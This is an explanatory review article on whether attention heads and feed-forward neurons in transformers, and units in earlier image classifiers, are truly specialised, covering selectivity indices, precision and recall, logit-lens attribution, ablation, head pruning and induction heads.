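# Noisy promotion and selectivity: whether attention heads and neurons in language models are specialised

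## Transformer components and what it means for one to be specialised

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a mark such as a closing bracket. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer uses attention heads and feed-forward neurons to revise a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the text. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time. The word "component" refers to both.

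Even a small model has tens of thousands of components. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs, have often hoped that single components would have jobs that can be named, such as matching brackets or recognising French. Experiments can test whether they do, but the answer depends a good deal on how researchers define and measure a job.

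### How components add up to a prediction

At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for that token, and each component then adds its own output vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. Later components take the stream as their input, so their outputs depend on earlier ones even though all the outputs are combined by addition.

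An attention head computes a "value" vector from the residual stream at each position it can see. It averages these vectors, giving most weight to the positions that best match the current one, then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Textbooks usually describe a layer as stacking its heads' averaged vectors end to end and multiplying the stack by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head, $W_O^{h}$, and observed that the product is the sum $\sum_h W_O^{h} r^{h}$, where $r^{h}$ is the averaged vector of head $h$, so each head contributes a separate term.

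The same holds for neurons. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the output of a feed-forward layer for an input vector $x$ as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Here $k_i$ is the neuron's input vector, $f$ is a fixed non-linear function, and $v_i$ is the neuron's output vector. Training fixes $k_i$ and $v_i$, so only the coefficient $m_i$, the neuron's activation, changes from one input to the next.

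Usage varies slightly. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models complete brackets, uses "neuron" for $v_i$ alone. It also reports lower totals than other papers. It lists 9,216 neurons for GPT-2 Small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, while Geva and colleagues count about 36,000 (12 layers of 3,072). For GPT-2 XL it lists 76,800, while the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives 307,200. In both cases the lower figure equals the number of layers times the width of the residual stream, which is a quarter of the number of hidden units per layer, so any share of "all neurons" calculated from those totals needs care.

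After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one column $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, its logit. Because the stream is a sum, so is the logit (leaving out bias terms):

$$\mathrm{logit}(t) = e \cdot u_t + \sum_{\text{heads}} h \cdot u_t + \sum_{\text{neurons}} m_i\,(v_i \cdot u_t),$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $h$ a head's output vector. Geva and colleagues call $v_i \cdot u_t$ the static score of a token. A neuron thus ranks the whole vocabulary in one order that never changes, and the input settles only how strongly that ranking applies, or, if $m_i$ is negative, turns it upside down. A head has no such fixed ranking, since its output vector depends on which tokens it draws from.

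A final function, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. If a component raises the logits of the right answer and its closest rival by the same amount, it doesn't change how probable one is relative to the other.

Before unembedding, most models apply layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. The sum is exact if this divisor is held at its value from the actual run, but removing a component changes the divisor, and with it every other component's term. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports the size of the resulting error in GPT-2 Small. The researchers compared each head's term for the correct token with the real change in that token's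 logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. Over 1,000 sequences of text, the average gap was 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The gap was zero in a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to run without normalisation. In an ordinary model, then, a head's term is a rough guide to the size of its effect. The order in which the head's output ranks tokens is more reliable, because the divisor is the same for all of them.

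### Reading a component and intervening on it

The logit lens uses this additive structure. It multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens' logits the vector raises and which it lowers. Researchers first applied the lens to the whole residual stream partway through a model, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes how to apply it to single components, a method it calls direct logit attribution. Rai and colleagues apply it to each head's output and each neuron's $m_i v_i$. A component "promotes" a token when it raises the token's logit by more than a stated threshold, which the experimenter chooses.

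The lens has known faults. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens is biased towards some vocabulary items until the very end of the network, and that it does poorly on several other models, including BLOOM and OPT 125M. These results concern the residual stream as a whole. For single components, the larger worry is that the lens measures only direct effects on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a hypothetical example in which an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Through the lens, the neuron would appear solely responsible for the prediction, although the prediction fails without the head.

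Detecting indirect effects requires intervening in the computation. Ablation does this by replacing a component's output with zero, or with its average over a set of inputs, and measuring what changes. Zero is an arbitrary value and may put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. An average is less disruptive, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that it removes only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If all the inputs are lines of code, a head's contribution to representing them as code remains after the ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of ablation in an image network, reports that such choices can change the conclusion and often go unstated.

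Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it took on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example of factual recall, one runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, and patches it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching an activation from a corrupted input into a run on the original input tests whether the component is necessary, and patching in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results when either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, because corrupting one head then changes nothing, while restoring one head recovers the answer.

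A circuit is a subset of a model's units that researchers think is responsible for a given behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda say that the usual tests do not show that a circuit is the smallest such subset.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Claims about single components often rely on two ratios, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a component's responses or promotions that occur when they should. Recall is the share of cases requiring a response or promotion in which the component produces one. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.

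Suppose a model is given 100 unfinished lines of code, of which 50 need the token ")))" and 50 need "))))". A component promotes ")))" on 60 of the lines, and it is the right token on 40 of those. The component's precision is 40/60, or 0.67, its recall is 40/50, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.73. A component that promotes ")))" on every line has an F1 of 0.67, only slightly lower, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.50. Precision should be compared with the share of cases in which the token is right, because a component that makes no distinctions at all will reach that share.

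### Three senses of "specialised"

A component may be specialised in what activates it, responding to one kind of input, such as three-bracket lines, and not to others. Testing this requires only the activations and a cut-off. Feldhus and Kopf's survey, for example, counts a neuron as having fired when its activation is above zero.

A component may also be specialised in what it promotes, raising one output only when that output is right. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) formally distinguishes two functions, one from the input to the activation and one from the activation to the model's output, and promotion concerns the second. What activates a component can differ from what it promotes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature (in their usage a neuron or some other direction in a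 model's internal space) that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition and promotes the concept of war. Both facts are needed to see that the feature helps to produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Across four models, they found that descriptions based on a feature's activating inputs were generally better at predicting what would activate it and worse at capturing its effect on the text the model then wrote.

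In the remaining, causal sense, a component is specialised if removing it harms one task and spares others. Testing this requires at least two tasks, because a removal that ruins bracket completion may ruin everything else too.

A neuron can pass the first of these tests and fail the other two. In an invented example using the same hundred lines of code, a neuron is active on exactly the fifty that need ")))" and on no other text, so by its inputs it could hardly be more specialised. But its output vector adds 3 to the logit of ")))" and 2 to that of "))))", so it promotes a wrong token every time it promotes the right one, which Rai and colleagues call noisy promotion. And if the other components already give ")))" a lead of 2, ablating the neuron changes no answer on any task.

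A head could be active on every text, including English prose. On bracket lines, it would promote ")))" when that is correct and raise no rival token. On prose, it would write a signal that a later head needs to make verbs agree with their subjects. This head would fail the input test, look perfect through the logit lens on bracket lines, and fail the removal test because removing it harms both tasks. A head could also pass the removal test and fail the other two. It might be active everywhere and raise several tokens at once, yet removing it might harm only bracket completion.

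### Modular and distributed accounts

Accounts of how transformers compute range from modular, in which a few dedicated parts carry out each computation, to distributed, in which many parts carry it out jointly and also do other things.

If the modular account held for single components, each task would have a few heads or neurons that respond to its inputs and little else, and that promote its answers with high precision and recall. Ablating them would severely impair that task alone. Under the distributed account, most components would respond to a mixture of inputs and have low precision, low recall or both. Ablating one would have little effect, and ablating many would impair several tasks together.

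Recent claims fall at various points between the modular and distributed extremes. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) is near the modular end, reporting that each of several reasoning functions depends on a small number of attention heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) leans towards the distributed end. It splits a model's attention weights into learned pieces and finds none that is confined to a single head, though it calls this only indirect evidence of distributed computation. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) is in the middle, describing neurons that specialise in rare tokens but are scattered through the network, with no dedicated heads to feed them. Architecture also matters. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026), one head in a model built to keep its heads separate scored 48.3% on working out what a pronoun refers to, while the heads of an ordinary model of the same kind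 scored about 25% to 30% each.

Two complications make it harder to tell from the tests which account is right. One is backup, in which other heads sometimes make up part of the loss when researchers ablate an important head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they made up about 70% of it. A dedicated head with strong backup will therefore look dispensable when ablated, as the distributed account would predict.

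A module need not coincide with any set of components. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that selectivity is only a proxy for modularity, and that the proper test is a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A but spares B, and damage to another part does the reverse. They trained small recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and looked for separate parts behind two tasks that share no computation. In networks with tanh activation functions, they could separate the two tasks by ablating subspaces (groups of directions that each run across many neurons) but not by ablating sets of neurons. Ablating sets of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00, while ablating subspaces gave 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles and 0.47 when they did not.

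So low selectivity in heads and neurons is evidence against modules made of heads and neurons, but it leaves open whether a model has other kinds of modules. It is less clear how far the result carries over to language models, where Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning. They scored the subspaces by whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in each one shared its syntax or its meaning. This tests where information lies, and is a weaker test than damaging a subspace and seeing which task fails.

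## Measuring selective units in image networks, to 2020

Psychologists and neuroscientists argued about single units long before anyone examined them in language models. In a localist code, one unit stands for one thing, such as a word or a face, whereas in a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and every unit takes part in many patterns. An extreme localist unit is popularly called a "grandmother cell". *The Value of Failure in Science* traces the name to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969, about a surgeon who removes the brain cells that hold a patient's memory of his mother and then moves on to grandmothers.

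Many researchers had dismissed the idea of grandmother cells by the time the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended it in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). He cited recordings of single neurons that responded very selectively. He also distinguished what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. For example, a unit that codes only for the word "blue" may still respond weakly to "blur" because the two words look alike. Bowers limited the theory to familiar things. He insists in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that nobody ever proposed that single neurons code for faces a person has not seen before.

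Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that a code is localist only relative to a chosen set of things. A unit for the letter "t" at the start of a word is localist for letters but distributed for words, since many words begin with "t". They added that nobody can show that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. One study they discuss found one neuron among 850 that responded strongly to just one of 27 faces, but it might also have responded to faces the experimenters didn't show. Testing is easier in artificial networks, because researchers can record every unit's response to every training image, but they still have to choose which set of things to test the units against.

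### Three measures of selectivity

Most of the early work used convolutional networks, which classify images. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of activations. The studies below usually count one whole map as a unit. In the fully connected layers that come after the convolutional layers, a unit is a single neuron.

The strictest measure comes from the localist side. If $a(x)$ is a unit's activation on image $x$, the unit is localist for class $A$ when

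$$\min_{x \in A} a(x) > \max_{x \notin A} a(x),$$

so that its responses to the class don't overlap with its responses to anything else. Bowers and his colleagues had found such units in small recurrent networks that they trained to recall several words at once, though not in networks that learned words one at a time. Their explanation was that distributed patterns for several words would blend into an ambiguous mixture.

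*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) used a much looser measure. Online workers saw the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, named their common theme and marked any that didn't fit it. The unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. One of the networks was trained only to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens, yet its last convolutional stage had six units for lamps, nine for people and fifteen for buildings. Of the 256 units in that stage, 115 did not detect objects.

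The workers chose each theme after seeing the images, which makes a high score easier to reach. This kind of precision also does not measure recall, although Zhou and colleagues drew precision-recall curves for some of the objects. It covers only a unit's strongest responses, unlike the precision of token promotion that Rai and colleagues measure in language models.

A third measure, the class selectivity index, compares averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

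$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class on average, and 1 if it responds to only one class. Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class would score low.

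An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 classes with 1,300 images in each. A unit's 100 strongest activations, which average 50, are all for lighthouses. Its activations for all other images, including the other 1,200 lighthouses, are close to 10 and don't depend on the class. Its precision over the top 100 images is 1, but it separates only 100 of the 1,300 lighthouses from the other classes, a recall of 0.08, so it is far from localist. Lowering the threshold enough to catch half the lighthouses would also let in about 595,000 images of other things.

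The unit's mean activation on lighthouses is 13.1, which gives an index of 3.1/23.1, or 0.13. Subtracting 9 from every activation outside the top 100 raises the index to 0.65 but does not change the order of the images, the precision or the recall.

### One set of units, several verdicts

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied all these measures to the same units. They ran AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on the roughly 1.3 million photographs in the ImageNet collection and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They examined 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7).

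No unit was localist. In fc7, 1,487 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Across all units, the correlation between the two measures was 0.38. The table lists the unit with the highest index and the unit with the highest precision in each layer, with precision taken over the top 100 images.

| Layer | Chosen for | Unit | Selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
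| conv5 | highest index | 78 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| conv5 | highest precision | 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| fc6 | highest index | 582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6 | highest precision | 1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7 | highest index | 31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc7 | highest precision | 255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The index can be high even when precision is close to zero, because many units are inactive on most images. Their average activation over the other classes is then tiny, so a modest response to one class can produce a large ratio. For the same reason, a unit can score highly for several classes. Unit 0 in fc7 had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14%.

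Even units that do well on both measures miss most images of their class. Only 8% of Monarch butterfly images activated unit 255 in fc7 more strongly than every image of anything else, and no other unit in the network did better. Unit 1199 in fc6 is also a Monarch detector by the standard of Zhou and colleagues, since 59 of the 60 images that activated it most show Monarchs. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images (the unit's recall at that threshold), and 72 Monarch images did not activate it at all.

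The results are more mixed at a lower threshold. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall plus the share of other images that fall below the threshold, minus 1. The best value for unit 1199 was 0.82, so the unit exceeded the threshold on at least 82% of the Monarchs and on at most about 12% of everything else. Gale and colleagues instead stress that over 99% of the images above the threshold were false alarms, which is slightly more than their other figures allow (about 98.7%). The high share of false alarms mostly reflects how rare Monarchs are, at one image in 580, and it shows that a unit can carry a lot of information about a class but still be useless as a detector on its own.

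Measured selectivity also depends on the categories tested. Gale and colleagues replaced the themes that human raters had named with ImageNet's classes. By that standard, a unit that responded reliably to orange and black wings, or to dogs of any breed, would look unselective. They accept that unit 1199 probably responds to some feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

Gale and colleagues tested units that other researchers had picked out with a different method, Network Dissection, which measures how much the region of an image where a unit is active overlaps with a labelled object. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports units that match 51 classes of object among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, trained on scenes. A unit needs an overlap of only 4% to count as a detector, and the paper's airplane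 unit scored 9%. Gale and colleagues took the bus detectors from VGG-16 and two versions of GoogLeNet and ran them on 100,000 images, of which 300 showed buses. None had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most. One VGG-16 unit was on average ten times as active on buses as on other images, but 47 of its top 100 images did not show buses. That is far better than chance, which would put fewer than one bus in the top 100, but it falls short of the 75% standard.

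Human judgement doesn't settle which units are selective either. Researchers often generate artificial images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, then inspect them. When Gale and colleagues showed such images to volunteers, at least 80% of the viewers saw a common object for only 4.3% of the conv5 units and 3.1% of the fc6 units, against 59.3% of the units in the output layer. A claim that a network has selective units therefore means little without the measure, threshold and list of classes used.

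### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether selective units are useful to a network. They studied three networks: a small fully connected one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much the network's error rose on test images, and compared that increase with the unit's selectivity index.

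In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues obtained similar results with mutual information, which can also be high for units with information about several classes. They noted that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for simpler features such as edges or textures.

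One objection is that overall error can hide damage to particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy class by class and found that removing some units greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes. As a control, it compared units with random directions that each ran across many units. The units were more closely tied to individual classes, although the difference for overall accuracy was small. A unit that matters for only a few classes would count as specialised in the causal sense, even though removing it hardly affects overall accuracy. But Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that the class that lost accuracy in this study was not always the one the unit was selective for.

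Redundancy between units can also hide their importance, as backup does for attention heads. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which removing units one at a time showed the same weak relationship between selectivity and importance, but removing many together gave evidence that selectivity helps. They add that ablation can only show how removing a unit affects a network that learned to work with it in place, not whether the network needed to learn selective units at all.

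To find out, they changed the training. A network normally learns by minimising a loss that measures its classification errors. Leavitt and Morcos added a term for selectivity:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index over the network's convolutional layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units and a positive $\alpha$ rewards them. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting and left the output layer alone, since its units have to be selective for classes.

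Penalising selectivity in ResNet18, a convolutional network, raised its accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet from 51.6% to 53.6% as mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. At a mean selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with no penalty, and below 0.10 it got steadily worse. On CIFAR-10, a similar network lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell almost to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest setting, and a strong reward lowered it to about 25%. Adding a second goal to the training can't by itself explain the harm, because a penalty of the same size often helped.

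Selectivity could have shifted from single units to combinations of units, where the penalty did not apply. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective weighted combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective whatever the penalty. Those layers, which are close to the output, may therefore have kept class-selective directions that no longer lined up with single units. Saha and colleagues looked for this kind of module in subspaces.

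*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from these results that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead anyone trying to understand a network. The experiments show only that an image classifier can learn to do without selective units when its training discourages them. A network trained without a penalty on selectivity may still use its selective units. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that they tested only convolutional networks on standard image-classification datasets, and that other tasks might give different results.

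## First reports of specialised heads and neurons, 2019 to 2022

While ablation studies of image networks were casting doubt on selective units, researchers studying transformers between 2019 and 2022 described attention heads that track grammar, heads that copy, and neurons that store facts. They worked mostly with translation models, BERT and GPT-2, all small by present standards. Later work has revised many of their conclusions, but the labels are still in use. Feldhus and Kopf, writing in 2025, introduce the attention head as a specialist and cite the first of these studies in support.

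### Heads with named roles

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. Each model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, had six layers of eight heads. To find the heads that mattered, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the logit of the model's top choice and divides it, layer by layer, among the parts that contributed. A few heads in each layer had much larger shares than the rest. The researchers defined three roles based on where those heads attended.

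A head is positional if its largest attention weight falls on one relative position (in practice, the previous or next token) at least 90% of the time. A head is syntactic if its largest weight often falls on a word in a given grammatical relation to the current one, such as the object of a verb. Many related words are neighbours, so the head must also do at least 10% better than a rule that always picks the most common relative position for that relation. The third role, attention to rare words, had no cut-off. Each model had one such head, in its first layer. In a model trained on film and television subtitles, this head picked out the rarest token in 66% of sentences, excluding those made up entirely of very common words.

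Some syntactic heads were much more accurate than the rule. In the English–Russian subtitle model, the best head for finding an object's verb was right 84% of the time, against 46% for the rule. The best head for finding the noun that an adjective modifies was right 81% of the time, against 80% for the rule, so it may only have been attending to the next word.

These success rates are a form of recall. They count only words that have the relation in question and ignore where the head attends from other words, so false positives don't lower them. The positional test is stricter because it covers every token. All three roles describe where a head attends, which is the input side of specialisation, and not what the head then adds to the residual stream.

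### Removing heads

Voita and colleagues tested whether the roles mattered by attaching a gate to each encoder head that could turn it off, adding a penalty for open gates to the training loss, and training the model further. The subtitle model kept 4 of its 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.25 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. A model trained on more complex text kept 10 heads and lost 0.15 points. When the subtitle model had 17 heads left, it still had at least one for every role, and Voita and colleagues concluded that specialised heads are the last to be removed.

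As the further training removed heads, some of the remaining ones took on new functions, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the encoder needs these functions, but weaker evidence that it needs the particular heads that first performed them.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining. They measured how much each head mattered, but did not examine its role. Their English–French model had 96 encoder heads and a BLEU score of 36.05. When they removed the encoder heads one at a time, only eight removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the translations. At their 1% significance level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests. The largest loss from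 removing a single head was 0.53 BLEU points.

Removing many heads together did more harm. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how sensitive the model's loss was to each, then removed them from the bottom up. They could take out 20% of all the heads in the translation model, and 40% in BERT, without noticeable damage, but performance fell sharply after that. (BERT is a model that Google trained in 2018 to fill in blanks in text. Michel and colleagues used a version adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another.)

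Michel and colleagues' model scored about 30 with a fifth of its encoder heads left, roughly six points below its full score. When Voita and colleagues removed almost the same proportion of encoder heads with retraining, their model lost 0.15 points. The models and test sets differ, but the size of the gap suggests that many of the removed heads had been contributing something the remaining heads could learn to supply.

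Neither study measured a second task, so neither tested specialisation in the causal sense. Michel and colleagues came closest when they repeated their ablations on text from a different domain. The heads that mattered most for one kind of text tended to matter for the other, with a correlation above 0.5. Those heads are therefore important for the task as a whole, but they may also be important for other tasks.

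### Heads with several roles

Many researchers sorted BERT's heads into roles, and most gave each head just one. This method makes every labelled head look like a specialist, because it cannot record a second role. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) instead tested all 144 heads for each role separately.

For each role, they listed the tokens that a head with that role should attend to from a given position, and called this set a sieve. The sieve for a local head contains the tokens within about two places of the current one. A syntactic head's sieve contains grammatically related tokens, a delimiter head's contains the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the ends of sentences, and a block head's contains the tokens in the same sentence. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, the score for each role simplifies to

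$$\beta = \frac{A}{|S|/|I|},$$

where $A$ is the share of attention that falls on the sieve, $|S|$ is the number of tokens in the sieve and $|I|$ is the number in the input. A head with no preference scores 1. Pande and colleagues assigned a role when a statistical test on 1,000 inputs showed that the head's mean score was above 3. The test mattered because a few extreme inputs could inflate an average. They show one head that would have qualified on its average score but failed the test.

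They ran the tests on versions of BERT fine-tuned for four tasks. On average, 73% of heads were delimiter heads, and only 9% had no role. A mean of 70.9% of syntactic heads were also local heads, ranging from 42.1% to 88.8% depending on the task. When the researchers divided the roles into nine narrower ones, one head passed eight of the tests.

This doesn't show that most syntactic heads have two functions. Pande and colleagues point out that grammatically related words are often close together, so a head that simply attends to its neighbours can pass both tests. Voita and colleagues meant their positional rule to exclude such heads from the syntactic group.

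The threshold is also much easier to pass when the sieve is small. In an input of 40 tokens, a score of 3 requires 37.5% of a head's attention for a five-token local sieve, 15% for two delimiters, and 7.5% for a single related word. A head could meet all three requirements and still have 40% of its attention left for other tokens. Attention outside the sieve lowers the score, so the measure penalises some false positives, but only lightly when the sieve is small. A test that allows several roles can therefore overstate how many a head has, just as a one-role design understates it. Researchers returned to the question from 2023 with broader counts of heads and neurons.

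### Induction heads

The best-known specialised heads, called induction heads, copy from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Marta Quill" and, a page later, the model reaches "Marta" again. A head in an earlier layer has added to each position information about the token just before it. The induction head uses this information to attend to "Quill", the token that followed the first "Marta", and raises the logit of "Quill" as the next token. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, treats the two heads as a single circuit.

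*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by their copying alone. Given a sequence of the form [A][B] … [A], they predict [B]. The paper argues that in large models these heads also play a major part in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns and tasks from its prompt. If so, an induction head would be specialised in what it does but not in the causal sense, because its one characteristic operation is useful for many tasks. A head meets this definition if it copies when there is something to copy, regardless of what it promotes in other text, so the definition does not count false positives.

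Later ablations confirm that induction heads matter. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference, so the number removed doesn't by itself explain the damage. These results don't show whether the models can still do other tasks without their induction heads.

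### Neurons as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that a feed-forward layer works like a memory, in which each neuron's input vector is a "key" that matches some pattern in the text so far and its output vector is a "value" that raises the probability of tokens likely to come next. They studied a 16-layer model trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons. For each neuron, they collected the 25 passages that activated it most, each cut off at the token where the activation occurred. A graduate student then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

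The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6 per neuron. The patterns were mostly shared words in lower layers and more often shared topics in upper layers. For one neuron in the fifth layer, 21 of the 25 passages ended with the word "press", some about pressing buttons and others about journalists, and three fitted no pattern.

Twenty-five passages are a tiny sample of the text that activates a neuron. Geva and colleagues found that between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer are active on a typical input. The average neuron must therefore be active on at least a tenth of inputs, or about ten million positions in the training text. The students saw only the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. They had no passages with weak or zero activation for comparison, so nobody counted false positives.

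A neuron's strongest activations can easily hide the fact that it also responds to another kind of text. For example, suppose a neuron is active on a million passages about law and a million about cooking. Its activations average 5 on law and 4 on cooking, and both sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its 25 strongest activations will almost certainly all be on law, because the chance that even one is on cooking is below 1%. An annotator would therefore call it a law neuron. But if we count any activation above 3 as a response, the neuron responds to nearly every passage in both sets, so its precision for law is only about a half.

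Automated labelling had the same problem. Feldhus and Kopf describe a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, based on text that strongly activated that neuron. To test each explanation, a model used it to predict the neuron's activations. Only about one neuron in 300 had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Feldhus and Kopf also note that most methods of this kind give each neuron a single description, which hides any second role.

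Geva and colleagues also checked each neuron's output. They compared the token its output vector promotes most with the token that followed the passage that most strongly activated it. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In later layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with the 0.0004% expected from random guessing.

They then took the 100 neurons whose output vectors most strongly favoured a single token, and looked at the 50 passages that activated each neuron most strongly. For 54 of the neurons, the favoured token never came next in any of those passages. In their published examples, the favoured token came next in between 92% of passages, for a neuron that favours "part", and 4%, for one that favours "jail". These percentages measure precision, so they account for false positives, but only among each neuron's strongest activations.

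Other results in the same paper suggest that a layer's prediction usually does not come from a single neuron. In every layer, the top-ranked token in the layer's combined output differed from every individual neuron's top-ranked token in at least 68% of cases. When it did match a neuron's, it was often a common word such as "the" or "of".

### Neurons that promote concepts

In 2022, Geva and colleagues labelled neurons by the tokens they promote. Students read the 30 tokens that each neuron's output vector raises most and looked for themes shared by at least four of them. One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". This time, the students also labelled random vectors with the same mean and spread as a control. In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens from real neurons fitted a theme, compared with 16% for the random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were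 55.1% and 22.7%.

So the students did not just imagine the themes, though they also found some in noise and could fit only a minority of GPT-2's top tokens into a theme. Geva and colleagues think the true share is higher, because themes are hard to spot in a bare list of tokens. But top tokens alone are not enough to calculate a neuron's precision or recall, which also depend on when the neuron is active and whether those tokens are correct at those times.

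The researchers also studied what happens when a layer changes the model's leading candidate for the next token. In each case they looked at the ten neurons that contributed most to the layer's output. In a larger GPT-2 model, when the eventual prediction rose to first place, the neuron that favoured it most added 8.5 to its logit on average, and the neuron that opposed it most subtracted 4.9. For a token that lost first place, the figures were 4.0 and 3.6, and the average over all ten neurons was close to zero. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promotion, and that a token loses its lead because others overtake it. By the same figures, at least one of the ten neurons was usually promoting the losing token too, although a token that loses its lead in one layer isn't always the wrong answer.

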